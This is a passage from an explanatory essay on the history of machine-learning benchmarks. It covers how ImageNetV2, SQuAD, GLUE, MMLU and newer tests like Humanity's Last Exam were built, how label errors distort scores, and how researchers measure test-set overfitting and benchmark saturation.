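| Matched to the old images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
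| Highest selection frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the filtering rule alone moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks after AlexNet. But the matched set should have been as easy as the original, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71 with the same workers.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a picture is. The Flickr candidates had not been through ImageNet's original filter, so most were harder to recognise than the validation images. A candidate that scored 8 out of 10 was therefore more likely than a validation image with the same score to be a mediocre picture with lucky ratings. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with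 two-headed ones. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

In their simplified model of the problem, *n* workers rate each picture and two numbers, *α* and *β*, describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. The share of the matched set that is no better than the unfiltered candidates is then

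(*α* + *β*) / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

For their illustrative values of *α* = *β* = 2, this share is 4/14, or 29%, with ten workers and 9% with forty. It reaches zero only with infinitely many workers.

They then had 40 new workers rate each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder to recognise. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the old images on these better ratings cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty ratings per image still leave some noise, and correcting for it with a statistical model reduced the gap to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so later systems no longer clearly lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Overfitting would predict that later systems lose more, and they didn't.

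Adaptive overfitting could have added at most about 3.6 points, the remaining gap, to the average score, and other causes could explain part of that gap. For example, both the original workers and the new ones had approved the old images, while only the new workers had approved the ImageNetV2 images. Engstrom and colleagues also didn't account for differences between workers, some of whom mark more pictures than others regardless of what the pictures show.

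### Why the test set survived so much reuse

Statistical theory explains why researchers were worried. If they had fixed *k* systems in advance and tested them all on *n* images, then with 95% confidence no score would be off by more than

√(ln(40*k*) / 2*n*)

For a million systems and 50,000 images, this error is at most 1.3 points. That guarantee fails once researchers use earlier scores to design the next system. In the worst case, the error can grow roughly as √(*k*/*n*) for *k* systems and *n* images, reaching ten points after about 500 systems. Researchers have tested far more than 500 systems on ImageNet, so in practice they must have stayed far from the worst case.

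One possible reason is that researchers mostly build on results that clearly beat the record. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed a contest rule, the Ladder, that gives a team a new score only if it improves on its previous best by a clear margin, so that small gains from luck cannot influence its next attempt. They suggested that the research community behaves somewhat like this without a formal rule.

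Another reason is that the systems resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), which Hardt co-wrote, shows in theory and in experiments that this similarity lengthens a test set's useful life. If two networks get nearly the same images right and wrong, testing the second gives little chance of a higher score by luck. Similar models can still improve on one another, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

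The same holds beyond image classification. In 2019 *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the rankings that teams could see during more than a hundred Kaggle contests with the final rankings, which used separate test sets. It found little sign of substantial overfitting, and the effect on accuracy was typically less than one percentage point.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes critics' argument that researchers competing on a benchmark come to exploit its quirks. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the criticisms but argues that benchmarks worked anyway because their rankings carry over to other data even though their accuracy figures do not, a pattern that ImageNetV2 fits well.

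A preserved ranking is enough for choosing between methods, but it does not support statements such as "this system is right 83% of the time", on which the comparisons with people were based.

### Whether the gains carried over to other tasks

ImageNetV2 has the same classes as ImageNet, so it cannot show whether networks that do better on ImageNet are also better at other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) retrained each of 16 networks on a range of other image datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on these datasets too, and Recht and colleagues describe the relationship as roughly linear. Recht and colleagues also note that the other datasets were already well known, so the result cannot rule out overfitting to them.

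Most of those datasets consisted of web photographs that researchers had collected to compare models. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) instead chose six datasets built for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. On several of them, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, tested network designs rather than already trained networks. They randomly generated 500 convolutional designs that needed about the same amount of computation, trained each from scratch on ImageNet and on each of eight other datasets, and compared how the designs ranked on each dataset.

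| Dataset | Classes | Relation to ImageNet ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Insect species | 291 | Strong |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Medium |
| Coral reefs | 9 | Medium |
| Skin lesions | 7 | Medium |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Slightly negative |
| Natural scenes | 6 | Strongly negative |
| Power lines | 2 | Strongly negative |

Nearly every network classified almost all the images of concrete correctly, so there was little difference in accuracy to rank them by. On natural scenes and power lines, some of the designs that did best on ImageNet were among the worst.

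The number of classes explains part of this. When Tuggener and colleagues reduced ImageNet to 100 random classes, the designs ranked almost as they had on all 1,000. With only two classes, the ranking was practically unrelated to the original. Someone building a power-line detector would therefore learn little from ImageNet scores about which of several similar-sized networks to use.

A decade of ImageNet progress may still have helped with such tasks. The 500 networks were small, needed similar amounts of computation and were trained on ImageNet for only ten passes through the data, whereas the progress from AlexNet onwards came from much larger differences in design, size and training. That probably also explains why the relation here is slightly negative for CIFAR-10, while Hardt reports that well-known networks rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

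### Test sets built to be harder

ImageNetV2 was meant to be as hard as the original, but other researchers designed test sets to make ImageNet systems fail. For ImageNet-C (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and artificial snow, to the validation images, each at five strengths. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to about 39% on average.

The other sets in the table use new images, or a mixture of old and new.

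| Test set | How its makers chose the images | Accuracy at release | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (2019) | People photographed household objects at odd angles and in unusual places | 40 to 45 points below ImageNet | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-A (2019) | Web photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | About 2% | 90.2% |
| ImageNet-R (2020) | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 36% (ResNet-50) | 96.5% |
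| ImageNet-Hard (2023) | Images from seven datasets that the model CLIP got wrong however they were cropped | 39% | 62.5% on the images from ImageNet |

The later scores on the first three test sets are from CoCa, which achieved them in 2022 without any training on ImageNet. It also scored 80.7% on ImageNetV2, against 86.3% on the original images. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to earlier systems predicts about 76%, so pretraining on billions of varied images reduced the drop in accuracy as well as raising the scores.

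Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from about 2% to 90% in three years partly because the test set consists of pictures that one kind of network failed on. ResNet-50 can fail on a picture that isn't especially hard for a different system. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also have only 200 classes each, which leaves fewer possible wrong answers. But ResNet-50 also had only 200 options on ImageNet-R and got barely a third of the images right, so most of the improvement on that test set must be real.

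### Label errors in the newer sets

The newer test sets use ImageNet's class names, and their labels have problems too. To estimate how many labels are wrong, Volkov and colleagues used two very different models, GPT-5.4 and the image-text matching model SigLIP2-g. Among images on which the two models gave the same answer, they counted how often that answer conflicted with the label. For comparison, they did the same with ImageNet images from the same classes, using the corrected ImageNet labels.

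| Test set | Conflicts | Conflicts on corrected ImageNet | Ratio | Estimated minimum of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 11.2% | 4.7% | 2.4 | 436 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 14.8% | 2.6% | 5.8 | 433 of 7,500 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 | 456 of 30,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 13.4% | 4.7% | 2.8 | 2,861 of 50,889 |
| ObjectNet | 9.0% | 5.3% | 1.7 | 436 of 18,574 |

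Volkov and colleagues conclude that these sets have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate. That wording is easy to misread, because the comparison is with ImageNet's corrected labels, not its original labels, 12% of which are wrong. On the corrected labels, a conflict usually means that both models are wrong.

The last column subtracts the conflicts that the models' shared mistakes would produce. This is accurate only if the two models share mistakes equally often on both sets of images, which is doubtful for images chosen to be difficult. On ImageNetV2, the set most like the original, the estimate is 4.4% of the images. This could explain much of the fall in accuracy that Engstrom and colleagues left unexplained, but the two corrections overlap because workers seldom mark a picture as matching a wrong label.

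### How selecting failures gathers wrong labels

A system that correctly names the object in a mislabelled image is marked wrong. A test set built from images that systems get wrong will therefore include many with bad labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on the ImageNet validation set, using corrected labels to identify which original labels were wrong.

Let *π* be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of all images that every chosen system gets wrong, and *c* the share of mislabelled images that they all get wrong. The share of wrong labels among the images kept is then

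*θ* = *πc* / *f*

On ImageNet, the share of wrong labels, *π*, is 11.1%. When Guo kept only the images that a single ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. When he kept only those that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 3.8% of the images remained, and 61% of those had a wrong label. By the formula, about 21% of the wrongly labelled images passed this second filter (*c* ≈ 21%), compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Across many such filters, the share of wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of images kept was halved.

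A further 26% of the surviving images were also unsuitable for a benchmark. They were correctly labelled but showed several listed objects, so a system could be marked wrong for naming a different one. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object that no classifier could name.

ImageNet-Hard used a filter of this sort, keeping a picture only if CLIP failed on all 324 crops of it (36 sizes at nine positions). Its makers then removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still unreliable. Guo matched about half of the benchmark to its ImageNet originals and could check 5,464 images against the corrected labels. For 32% of these, none of the benchmark's accepted answers matched anything in the picture. One person, who could not see any model's answers, checked a sample of the images from other sources and found 41% of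 the labels wrong.

Low scores on ImageNet-Hard are therefore partly due to flaws in the benchmark. The best of Guo's 103 models scored 62.5% on the ImageNet images, and about half of its mistakes were on images with no correct answer available. But the model had also gained points by matching wrong labels, so correcting the labels helped it less than this suggests. On images that show a listed class, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3% when Guo counted just the classes actually present. The ranking barely changed, with models in the top ten moving by at most two places.

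ImageNet-A seems to have avoided the problem. One person checked 200 of its images and found wrong labels on 10% of the 140 that were clear enough to judge, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. The other 60 were too unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The filter restricted ResNet-50 to 200 classes, and Guo found that filtering this way favours wrong labels less strongly. People then picked out clear pictures of single objects, which probably helped too. Two language models that Guo used as judges missed almost all the errors the human checker found, so an automatic check would have made the labels look cleaner than they are.

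Some images are hard to classify even when their labels are correct. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept those for which two separate relabelling projects agreed that the picture showed the labelled class and no other. This left 444 images, just under 1% of the validation set. A different group of 36 models, many of them pretrained on very large collections, averaged 44% accuracy on these images.

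## Whether later AI benchmarks followed the same curve

ImageNet scores rose quickly and passed the human reference in 2015. The rise then slowed, while researchers found errors in the labels and built harder test sets. Benchmarks for language models went through similar stages from 2016 on, mostly in less time. The main difference is that researchers kept trying to beat the ImageNet record for about seven years after systems had passed people, whereas they soon moved on to harder language benchmarks.

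### SQuAD and its new test sets

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, describe how online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with an answer that appears word for word in the text. A system has to pick out the right words. The main score, F1, measures how far its answer overlaps with a person's. If *P* is the share of the system's words that are in the person's answer, and *R* is the share of the person's words that the system included, then

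F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a system answers "in 1937" where the person wrote "1937", *P* is one half, *R* is 1, and F1 is 67%.

The first model scored 51.0% on SQuAD in June 2016, against 86.8% for people. Later comparisons used a higher human score, 91.2%. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), systems passed that score in September 2018, 27 months after SQuAD's release. By then, a second version, SQuAD 2.0, had added more than 50,000 questions that the text does not answer, which a system must recognise and leave unanswered. The best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 66.3% in May 2018 and passed the human score of 89.45% ten months later, in March 2019.

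The SQuAD 2.0 curve then flattened. The top score on Stanford University's leaderboard was 93.2% in June 2021. The record had risen by 23 points in the first ten months and by less than four points in the next 27 months. The slowdown also appears in log-odds, which rose by 1.46 in the first period and 0.48 in the second.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, checked SQuAD for adaptive overfitting much as Recht and colleagues had checked ImageNet. They repeated the original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, as well as on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They tested more than 100 leaderboard models on the new questions.

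| Source of the new questions | Average gap to original score, models (points) | Same gap, people (points) | Points gained per point on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

On new Wikipedia questions, models gained 0.92 points for each point they had gained on the original test. Even if overfitting caused all of the shortfall, it would explain only 8% of the progress on the original test. The drops on Reddit and Amazon text come from distribution shift, which barely affected human scores, as with ImageNetV2.

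Some of the paper's co-authors answered the questions for this comparison, after practising on 500 others. On the original questions they did about as well as the best models, and significantly better than the paid workers whose answers had set the human reference. The reports that machines read better than people therefore depended on a weak reference, much like the 2015 announcements about ImageNet.

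### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, which dates from spring 2018, averages a system's scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its makers described solving it as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods" (quoted in Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, *Dynabench*, 2021). Transfer learning applies what a model learned from one kind of data to another task.

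Two language models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text, OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT, soon scored 72.8 and 80.2. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) gives the best score as 70.0 at launch and 83.9 on 24 May 2019. It also reports that people who saw brief instructions and 20 examples for each task averaged 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best score had reached 88.4 by early July, about six weeks later.

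Models had passed the average human score on GLUE while still failing at parts of the task. GLUE includes a separate set of sentence pairs that test particular points of grammar, logic and general knowledge. Models scored 0.42 on this set and people scored 0.80, on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect. On some points, models did no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues had already prepared a replacement, SuperGLUE. They kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and chose six others from about 30 proposals, leaving out tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, and people scored 89.8. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that RoBERTa, a version of BERT with better training, reached 84.6 in less than three months, and that Google's T5 reached 88.9 less than three months after that.

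Systems had closed 96% of the gap with human performance in about half a year, but the last point took another year or more. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports the first single model to score above the human average, with 89.9 on 29 December 2020. Selecting tasks on which BERT did poorly may have made the early gains look larger, since a better model of the same kind could recover points quickly. ImageNet-A, built from one network's failures, had the same weakness.

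SuperGLUE's human scores are also less reliable than they look. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that people and systems were mostly scored on different sets of questions, because people answered only a sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 of 3,245 test questions. Its margin of error is about six points either way, so chance alone could explain why a leading model scored higher, at 92.4%.

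Pay may also have affected the human scores. The workers who set the human score on one news-reading task earned about $3.60 an hour, and models beat them by several points. Declerck and colleagues also found wrong answers in the official key. For example, the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, although the passage says shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo.

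### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, some at the level of professional exams. Untrained online workers got 34.5% right. The paper estimates that experts would get about 89.8%, based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile where exam results were available, such as 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and on educated guesses elsewhere.

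OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU. In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported 60% for DeepMind's Gopher. Three months earlier, forecasters competing for prizes had predicted that systems would reach this level between June 2022 and June 2023. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023. That December, 39 months after MMLU's release, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using 32 sampled lines of reasoning for each question. This was just above the estimated score for experts.

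Researchers re-examined MMLU's answers sooner than they had ImageNet's labels. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual review of 5,700 questions and estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. The error rate varied widely by subject, and reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked and 26% of those on logical fallacies. A system that answered every sound question correctly and missed every faulty one would score about 93.5%, so Gemini Ultra may have been within four points of the ceiling. In several subjects, correcting the errors also changed the models' ranking, whereas correcting ImageNet's labels mostly left the ranking intact.

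### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions from many disciplines, all of which leading language models had failed before the questions were accepted. Phan and colleagues (2025) reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model had tools, so its score reflects more than what it could work out unaided.

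The makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. The refined set came less than two years after the original benchmark, whereas researchers first relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set eleven years after the dataset appeared and reviewed MMLU after four. An early check made sense because a set made from questions that models fail is especially likely to contain wrong reference answers, as Guo found with ImageNet.

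Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose even faster. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the research group Epoch AI released the set in November 2024. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of that year and was more optimistic than most forecasters. The rise is at least 6.6 in log-odds over 22 months, more than twice the rise in the ImageNet Challenge's winning top-5 accuracy over seven years. Log-odds from different tests are only loosely comparable, because they depend on how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

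### Whether benchmarks wear out faster

In its launch post for Dynabench, a platform for building tests, Meta AI gave the time to human-level performance as about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE. Kiela and colleagues plotted such histories together, on a scale that puts a benchmark's first score at −1 and the human score at 0:

height = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

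On this scale, RoBERTa's SuperGLUE score of 84.6 is −0.25, and T5's score of 88.9 is −0.04. The curves for newer benchmarks are much steeper than those for MNIST and ImageNet.

The starting and finishing dates are less certain than they look in the plot. Human error on MNIST is usually estimated at 0.2%, or 20 mistakes on the test set. The record was already 23 mistakes in 2012, so saying that MNIST took 14 years to reach human level would be about as reasonable as saying 18. ImageNet's six years are counted from the dataset's release to 2015, but half of them had passed before AlexNet.

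| Benchmark | Released | First score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet Challenge (top-5) | 2010 | 71.8% | Above Karpathy's 94.9%, 2015 | About 5 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0% | Above people's 91.2%, September 2018 | 27 months |
| GLUE | Spring 2018 | 70.0 | Above people's 87.1, by July 2019 | About 14 months |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Mid-2018 | 66.3% | Above people's 89.45%, March 2019 | 10 months |
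| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 69.0 | Above people's 89.8, December 2020 | About 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | Above experts' estimated 89.8%, December 2023 | 39 months |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Under 2% | 94%, September 2026 | 22 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8% | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 22 months |

None of the language benchmarks lasted as long as ImageNet, but the times don't get steadily shorter. MMLU lasted almost four times as long as SQuAD 2.0, which came out two years earlier. *Dynatask* (2022) puts SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE at about a year each, which is right for GLUE but too short for the first SQuAD and SuperGLUE.

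Contextual AI, which later updated the Dynabench plot, describes SuperGLUE as saturating even faster than GLUE. That is true of the first six months, but systems passed human performance no sooner on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. The company also notes that curves became slightly less steep after GPT-3, when researchers began testing models with few or no examples of the task. Newer benchmarks also started much further from their limit. A test on which the best model scores 2% leaves far more room for progress than one on which it scores 70%, so harder tests partly offset the faster improvement in models.

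### The shapes of other curves

These benchmarks are all famous, and their histories may not be typical. To sort curves by shape, Ott and colleagues needed at least five records spread over at least a year. Only 654 of their 3,765 benchmarks (17%) met that condition. Those 654 produced 1,079 curves because some had several scoring measures.

About a third of those curves rose early and then levelled off, as ImageNet's eventually did. The pattern is common, but most of the curves looked different. These figures exclude the 83% of benchmarks with too few results to show a curve, some of which may still be unsolved.

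Ott and colleagues also measured each new record as a share of a benchmark's total improvement. If *A* is the first result, *M* the best so far, and *R*ᵢ the *i*th record, the share is

*r*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) / (*M* − *A*)

AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet Challenge by 9.4 percentage points, which was 36% of the total fall from 28.2% to 2.25%. Because *M* is the best result so far, not the best possible, the latest record always brings the total to 100%, however far it is from the benchmark's ceiling.

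Steady progress on image classification began in 2013, earlier than on most other tasks. The largest relative gains in language processing clustered around 2018 and 2019, when pretrained models arrived. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks had no new records or no new results at all, while image classification still had new records well into 2021.

### Sixty language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and FrontierMath. They took most of them from the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and generally required a benchmark to appear in at least five reports. For each benchmark, they compared the best score with the fifth best. They found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60.

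Their index compares the gap between those two scores with the noise in them. Let *s*₁ be the best score, *s*₅ the fifth best and *n* the number of test questions. Then

noise = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *m*}, where *m* = √*n*

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / noise

index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is 1 if the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high and at least 0.9 as very high. A standard statistical calculation would use *n* instead of *m*, but Akhtar and colleagues discounted *n* because the benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always have low index values.

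Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend in the raw data is weak. Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the difference is not statistically significant. Age predicted saturation more consistently in a model that also accounted for other properties. However, that model used many properties and only 60 benchmarks, so its close fit is not very strong evidence.

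Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because of how the index is calculated. With the same scores, a test with 16 times as many questions has half as much noise in this formula, so *R* doubles and the index falls. Making tests larger is still good advice, since more questions help to distinguish systems that perform similarly.

Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that privacy doesn't help. Four benchmarks drawn at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So on a simple count, even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, the result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

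Several other apparent differences had more to do with age. English-only benchmarks were more often saturated than multilingual ones, but they were 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with known errors were also more saturated, and almost 21 months older. Tests written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of a similar age. There was no clear difference between multiple-choice and written-answer questions.

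### The saturation index on ImageNet

ImageNet was not among the 60 benchmarks, but its scores show how much the index depends on the discount. Five high scores on its validation set are 91.0%, 90.98%, 90.94%, 90.4% and 90.2%, so the first and fifth differ by 0.8 points.

| | With the discount | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test images counted (*m*) | 224 | 50,000 |
| Noise | 2.76 points | 0.18 points |
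| *R* | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| Index | 0.92 | 0.000000007 |

The discount determines whether ImageNet is rated very highly saturated or hardly saturated at all. With it, the formula treats ImageNet as having only 224 images, and a gap of 0.8 points is too small to distinguish from noise. Without it, the same gap is more than four times the noise, so the index is almost zero. The undiscounted result fits ordinary statistics better, because a lead of 0.8 points means 400 more images classified correctly.

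The index also depends on which scores are included. CoAtNet's 90.88% and the 91.1% of BASIC-L with Lion are missing from the list. If they replace the two lowest scores, the gap shrinks to 0.22 points, and the index becomes 0.99 with the discount and 0.23 without it. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that all the systems were tested on the same images, which makes differences between them easier to detect.

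Akhtar and colleagues tested the same setting on their own benchmarks. When they removed the discount, the benchmarks' order changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, on a scale from very low to very high. Their index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated, and the count of 29 depends on the discount.

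### Benchmarks renewed as models improve

Unlike a fixed test, Dynabench adds new questions as models get better. It collects them in rounds, with people trying to find examples that the current best model gets wrong. In one task, a person sees a passage and a label such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence that contradicts the passage. If the model picks a different label, other people check that the writer was right. Researchers then use the new examples to test models and to train stronger ones for the next round.

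The first three rounds of this task came from an earlier project called Adversarial NLI. Models that scored above 90% on older tests of the same skill could not get past 50% on its second and third rounds, where each answer was one of three labels. The models' mistakes also became harder to find, and in the later rounds fewer than one in ten attempts by online workers produced a confirmed error.

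Declerck and colleagues warn that such examples can overrepresent rare cases, or concentrate on the few weaknesses the writers notice. Kiela and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on one model by using two different designs together in a fourth round. They also planned to rely more on linguists, who should be better than untrained workers at finding new kinds of mistake.

A benchmark can fail to separate the best models even when its questions are regularly replaced. LiveBench replaces its questions to keep them out of training data, yet its top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%. Its index was 0.99, and would still be about 0.70 without the discount on test size. Akhtar and colleagues interpret this clustering as stagnation because the scores were far from 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which had a fixed set of questions, the top five models were spread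 over 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

### A proof that progress can stall

Repeated rounds may also stop producing better models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt analysed an idealised version of the process in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022). In each round, model builders find a classifier that is wrong on at most a small share *ε* of the current examples. People then find all of its mistakes, and the next set of examples mixes the original ones with the mistakes found so far, in equal parts. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers.

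The first few rounds help a great deal. Suppose that *ε* is 5%. In the second round, half of the examples are mistakes of the first classifier. The second classifier can be wrong on only 5% of the whole mixture, and so on at most 10% of those mistakes. The first classifier was wrong on at most 5% of all cases, so both are wrong on at most

10% × 5% = 0.5%

of them. A majority vote of three fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong on the same case. Shirali and colleagues prove that three rounds bring the error of the vote down to the order of *ε*², provided the original examples are similar enough to the full range of cases.

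Further rounds may achieve nothing more. Each new set of mistakes added to the mixture reduces the weight of the earlier sets, so a new classifier can repeat old mistakes without exceeding its allowed error. The proof shows that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the vote's error never falls below *ε*²/8, but it doesn't show that this always happens.

Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on a language dataset. They used only examples that an existing model had classified correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible in principle. The error levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, extra rounds did not close the gap between runs that began well and those that began badly.

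Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a share *ε* of the examples have random labels, no classifier can reliably get those examples right. People looking for mistakes keep finding them, so they come to make up a substantial part of the collection. The filters that Guo studied on ImageNet had the same effect, although they selected from a fixed set of images.

These results concern the accuracy of the models the process produces. A renewed test could still rank new systems after those models had stopped improving. Shirali and colleagues also found a better design, in which each step is itself a three-round process and the results go to a second vote. This lowers the error to the order of *ε*³, but it takes nine rounds of collecting mistakes, and each round has to wait for the one before.

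## Why image classification flattened early

Deep networks, meaning neural networks with many layers, set a record in speech recognition three years before AlexNet, and face recognition had few errors left to eliminate slightly before the ImageNet Challenge did. It is therefore not quite right to describe image classification, as people often do, as the first task that deep learning transformed and the first on which progress then levelled off.

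### Speech recognition before AlexNet

TIMIT is a small benchmark, with 192 sentences in its usual test set, on which systems transcribe the sequence of speech sounds in recordings. Older systems used one statistical model to track the order of the sounds and another to score how well each fraction of a second of audio matched each sound. In 2009 Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, in *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, replaced the second model with a deep network trained on a graphics processor. Their system had an error rate of 23.0%, against 24.4% for the best earlier method, a relative fall of only 6% compared with AlexNet's 36%. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, list 20.5% as the best deep-network result on TIMIT, but also 21.7% for a system without a deep network.

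Deep networks made a bigger difference on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations between strangers. Its measure is

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the reference transcript

In 2011 a speech recognition network with seven hidden layers cut the error rate on one set of phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports a fall from 23.6% to 17.0% on the test set that later records use. Both are relative falls of about 30%, close to AlexNet's a year later.

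| Year | Switchboard system | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Statistical model | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% |
| 2011 | Deep network, 309 hours of training speech | 17.0% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

The rows before 2011 are only roughly comparable with the rest, because the recordings and the amount of training speech differed. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, put human error at about 4% and expected systems to match it within a decade. Seventeen months later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, announced that Microsoft's system had matched human accuracy. But they had measured human error at 5.9%, an easier target, and the system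 beat it by about 21 words in 21,400.

IBM then hired its own transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) report 5.1% for the best transcriber, which IBM's system did not match that year. They also note that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test recordings appear in the training data, which helps a program that memorises voices.

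Switchboard's error rate halved roughly every three and a half years from 2011 to early 2017. Over the next four years, it fell at a pace that would have taken almost twelve years to halve it. So this curve also flattened, on a logarithmic scale as well as a linear one.

### Face verification by 2015

Labeled Faces in the Wild tests whether a system can tell if two photographs show the same person, using 6,000 pairs. *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016) describes it as the standard benchmark for many years. According to the main results listed in *DeepID3* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2015), the best accuracy rose from 95.2% in 2013 to 99.53% in February 2015, so error fell tenfold in about two years. Error on the ImageNet Challenge took seven years to fall by slightly more.

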